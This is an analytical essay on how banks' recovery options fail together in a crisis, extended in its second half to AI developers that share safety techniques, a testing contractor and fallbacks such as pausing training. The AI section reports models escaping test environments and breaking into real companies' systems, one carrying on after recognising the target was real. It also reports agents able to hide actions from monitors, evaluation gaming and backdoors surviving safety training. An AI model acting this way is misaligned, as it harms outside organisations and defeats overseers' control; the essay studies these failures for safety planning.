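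Collecting the extra €2bn needn't cause crowding either, because a bank that earns €0.5bn a year can build it up by paying no dividends for four years, though shareholders won't like this. Angeloni and colleagues think banks' common worry that higher capital requirements would make their services worse is overstated. American non-bank mortgage lenders, which have no insured deposits, fund themselves with substantially more equity than banks do while making similar loans. The comparison covers only mortgages, as Angeloni and colleagues acknowledge, and other kinds of banking might need more debt.

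A buffer is also limited protection against depositors who no longer trust the bank, as the failure of Credit Suisse showed.

#### Debt that turns into equity

A bank can also arrange in advance for some of its debt to become capital when needed. In Europe, the main instrument for this is the additional tier 1 (AT1) bond. If the bank's CET1 ratio falls below a set trigger, the bond either converts into shares or loses some or all of its value. Both reduce the bank's debt and raise its CET1. Investors have already provided the money, so the bank doesn't have to find new investors in a panic. Karamichailidou and Mayes consider such instruments the most plausible way to recapitalise a troubled bank, because nobody has to make a decision at the time.

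The trigger makes a big difference. Suppose the example bank has issued €1bn of AT1 bonds that convert at a ratio of 7%. When its ratio falls to 6%, the bonds convert, its CET1 rises from €3bn to €4bn and its ratio recovers to 8%. If the trigger is 5.125%, a common level in Europe, nothing happens at 6%. The bank would have to lose another €0.44bn first, and by then depositors might be leaving. (Conversion brings in no cash, so it wouldn't pay them.)

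Angeloni and colleagues argue that most European AT1 bonds have triggers too low to help a bank recover. Banks can also save money by skipping AT1 interest payments or not repaying the bonds at the first opportunity, but investors treat either step as a sign of trouble, so a weak bank avoids both. Angeloni and colleagues propose higher triggers, though investors would presumably want a higher interest rate in return.

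Convertible debt could encourage shareholders to recapitalise a bank before the debt converts. Karamichailidou and Mayes cite a 2011 design by Charles Calomiris and Richard Herring that does this. Suppose €1bn of bonds would convert at €0.50 a share. That creates 2bn new shares, and the owners of the existing 1bn keep only a third of the bank. If the bank holds a rights issue while its share price is still €5, it can raise the same €1bn by issuing 0.38bn shares at €2.60 each (with the 40% discount from section 4). Shareholders who take up their rights keep their full stake.

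The rescue of Credit Suisse exposed two weaknesses of AT1 bonds. The bank's capital ratio was still far above any trigger when its clients fled, so its CHF 16bn of AT1 bonds did nothing to help it recover. The Swiss authorities wrote them off only during the final weekend, under a clause that allowed this if the state provided support. The write-off then unsettled the market for other European banks' AT1 bonds, and rumours spread that Deutsche Bank would be next. A bank doesn't have to compete with other banks for buyers of the bonds it has already sold, but it may be unable to sell more once another bank's investors have lost everything. Insurers or investment funds that hold the bonds of many banks could also lose money on them in a common shock, which would leave them with less to spend on the banks' shares and subsidiaries.

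### Ordering banks to raise equity early

Banks tend to put off raising equity until it is difficult. According to Angeloni and colleagues, managers are too optimistic about their own strategies and avoid anything that looks desperate, while supervisors hold back for fear of starting a run. They propose a special recovery regime for the largest banks that would start almost automatically when capital fell to a set level, with market prices or a loss of liquidity as secondary triggers. A supervisor could overrule the trigger but would have to explain why. The supervisor could also charge for large withdrawals to slow a run.

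Banks that raise equity sooner need less of it at any one time. If the ten example banks go to investors when their ratios fall to 9%, each needs €0.5bn to get back to 10%. Together they need €5bn, which is what investors are prepared to provide in the example in section 1. If they wait until their ratios reach 6%, they need €20bn. Banks that raise money early may have to ask again if losses continue, but they can spread their requests over a longer period.

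But automatic triggers could cause crowding as well as reduce it, because banks with similar loans would reach them at about the same time. The triggers would need to be high enough that investors were still willing to buy when banks reached them.

#### Why set the target in money?

Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, argue that supervisors should order weakened banks to raise a set amount of new capital rather than restore a capital ratio. A bank can restore its ratio by shrinking, which may suit it just as well as issuing shares. But shrinking is much worse for everyone else, because borrowers lose credit and falling asset prices hurt other banks.

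If ten banks with capital ratios of 6% all shrank to reach 8%, they would shed €125bn of risk-weighted assets, a quarter of the total. Debt overhang gives their shareholders a reason to prefer shrinking. If the target is instead an amount of money, banks can't meet it by shrinking, as section 6 explained. Such a target also discourages fire sales, because a bank that has to add €1bn of CET1 and loses €0.4bn on loan sales then needs €1.4bn. The results of the 2009 and 2011 exercises fit this argument, though economic conditions also differed.

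A capital target set as an amount of money can easily be too low. Martynova and colleagues cite European supervisors' 2010 stress test, which found that the banks that failed it needed only €2.5bn, while market estimates of the shortfall were around €300bn. The supervisor would also need to update the amount as losses grew, because a bank that raises the required €1bn and then loses €1bn is back where it started.

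Angeloni and colleagues want American supervisors to order banks with capital shortfalls to raise equity promptly. They cite a 2023 estimate by DeMarzo and colleagues that 1,926 American banks had assets whose market value was too low to repay depositors and certain other lenders in full. Filling the gap would have taken about $190bn, and giving the banks a 5% cushion about $400bn. Angeloni and colleagues consider this affordable because private equity funds had over $3 trillion waiting to be invested.

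That may be too optimistic. The ten banks in the 2009 stress test raised only $39bn from new issues in six months, so even $190bn would be nearly five times as much. Most private equity funds also raised their money to buy other kinds of company. Angeloni and colleagues argue that the order to raise equity would also separate banks that were merely short of cash from those that were insolvent. But depositors would learn this at the same time as the supervisor, and might run from any bank that couldn't find investors. The order would therefore be much safer if public money were available to banks that couldn't raise the equity, as it was in 2009.

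### Public backstops

#### Central bank lending

A central bank can lend to many banks at once because it creates the money it lends. Its loans save banks from having to sell assets in a falling market, and banks can borrow faster if they have already placed collateral with it.

The liquidity support for Credit Suisse and its merger with UBS totalled up to CHF 250bn. The Swiss government guaranteed CHF 100bn of this, about 12% of GDP, under an emergency law. The state made no loss, and UBS gave up the guarantees within five months, after paying about CHF 200m in fees. Angeloni and colleagues conclude that such support shouldn't have a limit fixed in advance. A fixed limit gives depositors a reason to leave before the money runs out.

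Central bank loans don't add capital, though. The other two proposals are meant to deal with that problem.

#### An emergency insurance fund

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took away some of the American authorities' powers to support troubled financial firms. They could no longer inject capital into the sector as they had in 2008, and the Federal Reserve could no longer make emergency loans to a particular firm. Gordon and Muller (2012), in *Confronting Financial Crisis*, argue that this left the authorities only one real option in a systemic crisis, putting one large firm after another into receivership. They expected this to amount to nationalising much of the financial sector, and thought the threat alone could make a crisis worse.

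One proposal is a $1 trillion "Systemic Emergency Insurance Fund" that would grow with the economy. All large financial firms, including hedge funds, would pay into it, and riskier firms would pay more. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC agreed, the Treasury could use the fund to inject capital into threatened firms, support receiverships or back the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. If losses exceeded the fund, the industry would have to make up the difference.

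The fund's final cost could be far smaller than its size. By October 2010, the Treasury expected to pay out about $475bn under the Troubled Asset Relief Program, its main rescue programme in the crisis, and to lose about $50bn of it. A third of that expected loss came from supporting the car industry.

Insurance works best when only a few members claim at a time, but in a systemic crisis, many of the firms that had to top up the proposed fund would themselves need help. The industry would pay only part of the $1 trillion in advance, so the Treasury would probably have to lend the rest and recover it over many years. Taxpayers would still bear the risk in the meantime, though the industry would eventually pay most of the bill.

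#### "Recap later"

In *Plug the gap*, Huertas (2020) proposes a facility for euro-area banks that have failed or are about to. Converting a failed bank's debt into shares works well only if the bank has enough of the right kind of debt. If it doesn't, the losses could reach depositors and trading partners, and customers might run from other weak banks.

Under his plan, every bank would pay a regular fee to a European backstop authority. In return, a bank approaching failure would have to sell the authority as much new debt as it needed. Suppose a failing bank has €1bn of CET1 left, needs €5bn to reopen, and has only €1.5bn of debt that the authorities can safely convert. It sells €2.5bn of new debt to the backstop. The resolution authority then converts all €4bn of this debt into shares, which brings the bank to €5bn, and its depositors lose nothing. The backstop's debt would be converted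 last, so private investors would take losses first.

Banks wouldn't have to compete for this money, because the facility would cover all of them. When Huertas wrote, many banks were still short of convertible debt, by around €100bn in total. The requirements he describes took full effect in January 2024, so the shortfall is probably smaller now.

The facility could help recovery only indirectly, because it starts only after recovery has ended. Shareholders would know that the authorities had the means to take over the bank and wipe out their stakes, so they would have good reason to recapitalise it first.

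### Does the promise of help encourage risk?

The main objection to all of these backstops is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. If banks expect the state to provide capital in a panic, they have less reason to build buffers or look for options their rivals don't use.

Gordon and Muller think people exaggerate moral hazard at individual firms as a cause of crises. The fund they propose would be available only in a systemic emergency, so a firm that got into trouble alone could still fail, and its shareholders, staff and unsecured creditors would lose money. They accept that moral hazard across the whole financial sector could be real, because lenders might be less careful if they expected the government to protect the sector. But they argue that the alternative is worse, because creditors who expect a series of receiverships will withdraw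 their money at the first sign of trouble and make the crisis more likely.

This is a reasonable answer to the general objection, but it doesn't fully deal with the "too many to fail" problem from section 4, in which the prospect of a joint rescue encourages banks to make the same loans. The fund's fees would discourage this only if they were higher for banks that resembled each other, and that resemblance would be hard to measure.

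The terms of public support may matter more than whether it exists. In Martynova and colleagues' model, the threat of a public capital injection works only if the terms are harsh enough. The capital the US Treasury offered in 2009 carried a 9% dividend, limits on executives' pay, a ban on other dividends and a right for the Treasury to buy more shares, so banks had good reason to look for private investors instead. In the Credit Suisse rescue, by contrast, shareholders received CHF 3bn from UBS while AT1 bondholders lost everything, which is a weak warning to other banks' shareholders.

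Karamichailidou and Mayes doubt that large banks could do without public support in a widespread crisis. They argue that serious trouble at a large bank is usually part of a wider problem, so investors are short of money just when the bank needs a lot of it. Buyers also have little time to examine the bank, and may want a guarantee against losses they haven't found. Even if private investors provide all the capital, the state may still have to restore confidence in other banks.

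If Karamichailidou and Mayes are right, banks and their creditors will expect a rescue even if the government refuses to arrange a backstop in advance, so refusing doesn't remove the moral hazard. It only means that the government has to work out the terms over a weekend. Their view is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the record since 2007 supports it, because governments or central banks stepped in every time many banks came under pressure at once. The EU bars banks from counting on state support in their recovery plans, and this rule is still useful because it makes each bank show how much private money it would lack.

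### Does resolution work better?

If recovery fails and the state won't help, the bank goes into resolution. Beck, Radev and Schnabel (2020), in *Bank Resolution Regimes and Systemic Risk*, find that resolution may also work better for one bank than for many.

They scored 22 countries on 22 features of their resolution rules, such as whether the authority could replace a bank's managers without going to court. They then looked at how 760 banks' contributions to systemic risk changed after major shocks, using this measure:

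Contribution = the banking system's loss on a very bad day when the bank is in distress − its loss on a very bad day when the bank is in a normal state

One study compared the 80 days before each shock with the seven days that began with it. After four bad system-wide shocks, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers, risk rose more in countries with more complete resolution rules. When Greece needed a bailout in 2010, for example, the average bank's contribution to risk rose by about 0.63 percentage points. The rise was 0.22 points larger in South Korea, which had 12 of the features of resolution rules, than in Spain, which had eight.

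The study found no such effect after shocks at single banks. When Deutsche Bank announced a large loss in 2016, risk rose by 0.10 points less in a country whose resolution rules had 19 features than in one with 14. The pattern was similar after Société Générale's trading losses in 2008. In two other cases, Bear Stearns and Portugal's Banco Espírito Santo, the resolution rules made no clear difference.

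A plausible explanation is that creditors of other banks learn from strict rules that they could be next to lose money. But several things make the result uncertain:

- None of the 22 countries had the main rules for converting creditors' claims into shares before 2010. Three of the four bad shocks therefore can't show how those rules work in a crisis.
- Risk also fell more after good news in countries with fuller rules. Their banks may simply react more strongly to all system-wide news, for reasons that have little to do with resolution.
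- The line between the two kinds of shock isn't clear. In a 2019 draft of *Bank Resolution Regimes and Systemic Risk*, Beck and colleagues classed the collapse of Bear Stearns as system-wide, but they later moved it to the bank-specific group.
- The study doesn't cover whether strict rules make banks more careful beforehand, which is one of the main reasons for having them.

The United States had both unusually complete rules and a central role in the 2007–08 crisis, which could have distorted the comparison, but Beck and colleagues got similar results without American and Japanese banks. They don't conclude that countries should abandon resolution, because having a designated resolution authority seemed to reduce the damage from bad system-wide shocks. In a summary for VoxEU, they raise the possibility of a strictly limited exemption that would let governments recapitalise banks in a systemic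 crisis without first imposing losses on creditors. The exemption would bring back moral hazard, and a government under pressure might use it too readily.

### What are recovery plans still good for?

A recovery plan is most useful when one bank is in trouble and others are healthy enough to buy its shares or businesses. It can also help early in a common shock, before most banks need money.

Karamichailidou and Mayes suggest a more modest aim for recovery options in a full systemic crisis, which is to make a rescue quicker and cheaper. For example, if a bank has already worked out how to separate its insurance business, a government that has to support the bank can require it to sell that business once markets recover. The bank's own options can also reduce the public money it needs.

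In the worked example in section 7, the ten banks need the equivalent of €20bn of new CET1 to get back to a ratio of 10%. After two rounds of the joint test, their options are worth €13bn, which leaves €7bn for a public backstop to cover. If nobody buys any shares, businesses or loans, the options are worth only €3bn and the backstop has to cover €17bn. A finance ministry that had figures like these before a crisis could decide how large a backstop to arrange and how much to charge the banks for it.

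## Do AI developers that share safety techniques face the same problem?

Developers of advanced AI also depend on safety measures that could fail for many of them at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train their models in broadly similar ways, and in 2026 it emerged that all four had used the same contractor for some of their safety tests. If a shared technique or supplier fails, each company will need a fallback, such as an earlier model or a pause in training.

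A shared flaw can disable several developers' safeguards at once, much as a market panic can make several banks' recovery options unavailable. Crowding matters much less among developers because no market price links them, so one can withdraw a model without making it harder for another to do the same.

### Which safety techniques do developers share?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Pretraining gives a model most of its abilities but doesn't reliably make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers add that behaviour afterwards, mostly by giving the model feedback on its answers.

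In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give the kinds of answer that are rated highly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes RLHF as a default part of many developers' training. In a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model does some or all of the rating, following written principles. RLAIF should be easier to extend to large amounts of data and to harder tasks.

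Developers also add protections around the finished model. Classifiers detect and block dangerous requests or answers, and monitoring systems look for misuse. Anthropic normally applies both to models on general release, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Before release, developers test what a malicious user could do with a model, often with help from outside contractors.

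Few people expect any one of these measures to be enough. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both favour "defence in depth", which means combining several safeguards in case one fails. Dung and Mai show how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the figure is still 10%, so nine of the ten add nothing. Real safeguards probably lie somewhere in between. By the formula in section 5, two such safeguards fail together 1% of the time if they are independent, and 5.5% of the time if the correlation between their failures is 0.5.

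### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

To find out how much the weaknesses overlap, Dung and Mai compared RLHF and RLAIF with five other techniques:

- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a person or a weaker model trains a more capable one, in the hope that it will learn to do better than its teacher.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
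- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

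They then considered seven conditions that might cause each technique to fail. In the table, "yes" means the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
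| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear* | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No* |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No* |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
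| Good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The asterisks mark three places where Dung and Mai are more pessimistic in their discussion than in their table. They write that extreme abilities could cause Scientist AI to fail, and that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to both deception and collusion.

In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues took models that had already had standard safety training and trained them further on one task, writing insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas.

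RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven weaknesses. They are also the easiest to use, because they fit how developers already train models. A developer that relies on all three resembles a bank whose plans to issue shares and sell assets both depend on investor confidence.

Debate and representation engineering share far fewer weaknesses. According to the table, only a failure to carry good behaviour over to new situations would defeat both, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. But they know of no highly capable general-purpose system that uses debate. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses in the table, but a developer that adopted either would risk falling behind its competitors. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for some time, and iterated amplification needs a person to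 divide up every task.

#### How tentative is this?

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They based most of their ratings on argument rather than measurement, and a "yes" can mean a small risk or a large one, so a technique with six weaknesses could be more reliable than one with two. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which they consider promising because these work so differently. A developer's whole set of safeguards may therefore overlap less than the techniques in the table do.

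One experiment suggests that different safety techniques can fail together. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour) could all fail to remove a hidden flaw from the same model. The flaw made the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in its prompt.

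Dung and Mai don't extend their argument from techniques to companies. If several developers rely on RLHF, a condition that makes it fail would probably affect them all eventually. But they may reach that condition at different times, because some of their models are more capable than others. The first developer affected could then warn the rest, whereas a market panic reaches every bank within days.

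Competition may also be making developers' safeguards more alike. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that when a few recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. This presumably raises standards, but it has the same drawback as asking every bank to fill the gaps in its recovery plan by looking at its peers' plans.

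### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that both get an ordinary multiple-choice exam question wrong give the same wrong answer. It covers 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 in a test of judging CVs.

When two related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which isn't surprising because one probably builds on the other. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although there is no publicly known link between them. The Google and Writer models were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions, so their agreement wasn't limited to a few coincidences. These pairs are extreme, but models in general agreed substantially on their mistakes, and more accurate models agreed more.

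*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that training them to follow instructions strengthens the trend. In techniques such as RLAIF, where one model checks another, a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks will miss some of them.

An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among them at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, which works out at an average of about 61%.

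Using several models to catch one another's mistakes may therefore disappoint. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A developer that polled its competitors' models because it didn't trust its own could easily end up with worse answers.

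All of this is indirect evidence about safety. Two models can pick the same wrong answer in a law exam because it looks tempting, but respond differently to a dangerous request. More accurate models may also agree on more of their mistakes partly because they get only the hardest questions wrong.

Developers' models also seem to differ a lot on safety. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit a gap in an evaluation to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every developer's training had failed in the same way, the range should have been much narrower. However, these rates are averages over 25 scenarios, and the best models could still fail in the same few.

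### One contractor, four developers

The clearest example of a shared failure came from a supplier, the Israeli security company Irregular, which tests how well AI models can break into computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model has to find secret information on a fictional company's network. The network is supposed to have no connection to the internet, so that the model can't do harm outside it.

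In 2026, some of these test networks were connected to the internet by mistake, and models from four developers broke into real companies' systems.

| Developer | When it disclosed the breach |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 4 August |
| Meta | 5 August |
| Google | By 18 September |

Anthropic's July disclosure did involve Irregular. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each at a different outside organisation. It had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was wrong. In Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, a Meta spokesperson likewise blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, who also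 reports Irregular's confirmation that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue. (Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's earliest were in April.)

The same error affected all four developers, but it would have left Anthropic's tests open in the same way even if Anthropic had been Irregular's only client. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Crowding would also have played a part if the time pressure came from working for several developers at once, but that is speculation.

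Constantin argues that the shared cause changes how to interpret the incidents. If four developers had separately lost control of their models, that would suggest the models had become too capable to contain, whereas one faulty test environment is a problem with a supplier. This seems right about how the models got out, but they behaved differently afterwards. In Anthropic's incidents, one model carried on after noting in its written reasoning that the target was real, another reasoned its way out of a correct suspicion, and the newest stopped. The damage from a supplier's error can therefore depend on the model, so it still helps if developers' models behave differently.

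OpenAI had another serious incident in July, unrelated to Irregular. Its models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave a test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against grouping this incident with the Irregular breaches, because they were technically different failures.

However, the Hugging Face incident led to the discovery of the error in Irregular's tests. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later and notified Irregular on 27 July. By the end of the month, Irregular had told the other developers. Banks in trouble tend to keep quiet for fear of starting a run. AI developers that disclose a problem risk embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, but their warnings don't damage other developers' safeguards.

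The public found out much more slowly, over seven weeks. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the error had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A developer that had used Irregular could ask about its own tests, but customers and regulators who wanted to know how many developers had the same problem had to wait for each one to announce it.

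### What can a developer fall back on?

An AI developer that discovers a serious flaw has several fallbacks that serve a similar purpose to a bank's recovery options. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how these fallbacks work, but most of what follows about developers sharing a flaw and using their fallbacks at the same time is inference.

#### Return to an earlier model

If a new model behaves dangerously, the developer can withdraw it and offer the previous one. This should work best when the problem comes from the new model's greater abilities. It may not work if both models were trained the same way, because the older one may have the same flaw in a form that is harder to notice.

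The older model isn't necessarily safer and might even be worse. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model was the one that continued its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic is careful not to read too much into this, because these were isolated cases, not a controlled experiment.

Several developers can go back to an older model at the same time without interfering with one another. Each may even lose less revenue than it would by doing so alone, because customers who don't want the older model have fewer newer ones to switch to.

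#### Restrict access

A developer can limit a model to trusted customers or delay its release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, cites Mythos, a model the company held back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

A developer can still restrict access to its model if a shared training technique is flawed, so restricting access is a useful fallback. But limits on customers don't protect against accidents in the developer's own research and testing, which is where the Irregular breaches happened. There, the developer depends on keeping the model contained, and containment can also have flaws that developers share.

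In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security flaw it had found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing its own defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the flaw could affect popular web software. If other developers used the same software to contain their models, they could have had the same flaw. Brotli's maintainers have since released a corrected version, so OpenAI's discovery protects everyone who installs it.

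If all the leading developers restrict access to their best models at the same time, some customers may switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and their developers can't take back. In Gray Swan's tests, open models were generally easier to manipulate with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Borrowers also have to go elsewhere when every bank cuts lending, but unlike in banking, the harm here falls mainly on users and the public and doesn't weaken the developers' own restrictions.

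#### Replace the safeguard

Switching to another safety technique helps least when both techniques share a flaw. If RLHF stopped working because checking a model's answers had become too hard, replacing it with RLAIF or weak-to-strong generalisation wouldn't help, since both depend on the same assumption. Developers have the least experience with the techniques that have different weaknesses, so switching to one might take years.

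Dung and Mai suggest keeping some techniques in reserve for when conditions change. For example, developers could prepare a way to train systems that don't resist being switched off, in case ordinary training begins to produce systems that do. This is probably AI's closest equivalent to a recovery option in a bank's plan. Like a subsidiary prepared for sale, it costs money in advance and may never be needed.

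If one developer finds a safeguard that works, many others can copy it without making it less effective.

But developers might have to compete for the people who check that a new safeguard works. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 with another group, Redwood Research. They found several weaknesses, including one that OpenAI's AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. Anthropic had also approached METR to review its Irregular incidents. If a shared flaw forced four developers to replace a safeguard in the same month, reviews like these could take much longer. There is no evidence that this kind of crowding has happened.

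#### Pause training

A developer can stop training new models until it has fixed the problem. A shared flaw can't disable this fallback, but the developer has to notice the flaw first. A pause doesn't affect models already in use, and it only gives the developer time to make repairs.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before restarting training on 1 October, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

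OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted some training after the Irregular incidents. Each company paused in response to its own incidents, not under a joint agreement.

Then, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had caused the delay, which was meant to improve Anthropic's security and the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

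### Is a pause cheaper if everyone pauses?

Suppose developer A is 13 weeks ahead of developer B, which is based in the same country, and 39 weeks ahead of developer C, which is based abroad. A pause delays progress by six weeks, and nobody makes up the lost time.

| Who pauses | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |
| A | 7 weeks | 33 weeks |
| A and B | 13 weeks | 33 weeks |
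| A, B and C | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |
| B | 19 weeks | 39 weeks |

If A pauses alone, it loses nearly half its lead over B. If B pauses too, A keeps that lead, but both lose ground to C. Pausing is the opposite of a loan sale because each developer loses less by pausing as more of them pause. It is closer to the joint borrowing by eight American banks in March 2020 (section 6).

But a pause that does A less harm isn't necessarily more attractive. If B pauses, A can increase its lead to 19 weeks by carrying on. Whatever B does, A's lead will be six weeks shorter if A pauses than if it carries on. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the ten banks face in section 3. Developers may therefore all want a joint pause and still fail to start one, unless each can make its own pause conditional on the others'.

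Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits this reasoning. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A report that Fudan University summarises argues that a pause by one developer would achieve much less than a joint one, because the developer would fall behind without making the world much safer.

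The pauses later in the year show that developers will sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. Two of the pauses have reported lengths, 11 days for OpenAI's in September and at least six weeks for Anthropic's, which began in November. Both are short compared with a lead of several months, and smaller research projects continued during Anthropic's. The pauses don't show that a developer would stop alone for a year, or when a rival was about to overtake it.

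It is also hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and had warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's essay, which may mean that investors weren't worried about a six-week delay, or may reflect buying by index funds, which had to buy the shares because an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day.

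Being able to check a pause matters even more when several developers pause together, because each needs to know that the others have stopped. An agreement to pause could also be illegal. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of an article on OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals to slow AI development, says that competitors who simply agree to slow down might be acting as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

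A law could solve both problems within one country. Amodei wants Congress to set a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The rule would apply to every leading American developer, so none would lose ground to another by obeying it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need international agreement. In the example, a national law would make only A and B pause, while an international agreement could make all three pause.

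### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Most of a bank's recovery options need money from someone else, but a developer can carry out most of its fallbacks itself. Withdrawing a model or pausing training is more like cutting dividends than selling a subsidiary, because the developer doesn't have to find a buyer or compete with rivals for one.

On the other hand, a bank can tell much more easily when it is in trouble, because it can watch its CET1 ratio and the other indicators in its plan. AI developers have no comparable measure of safety, and a fallback is of little use while nobody knows that the main safeguard has failed. For example, test networks stayed open to the internet without Anthropic or Irregular noticing, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

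AI developers also lack a public backstop comparable to a central bank, which can create money. No authority can create a working safety technique on demand, so if all the developers' safeguards fail for the same reason, the state can order the developers to stop but may not be able to give them working safeguards.

### Does any rule make developers plan for a shared failure?

No law in force in December 2026 appears to hold AI developers to an equivalent of the EU bank directive's test on simultaneous recovery (section 2). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from those models, and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Reports under these laws could help an authority notice that several developers had suffered the same failure, but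 only after it had happened.

Amodei's proposed law wouldn't clearly fill the gap. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists its five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and limits on the pace of development. A developer could satisfy the rules on assessment and testing by considering only its own models. The evaluators come closest to what bank supervisors do, and Amodei compares them to the officials who work alongside a bank's staff. If the same organisation placed evaluators in several companies, it might notice that the companies all depended on one technique or supplier.

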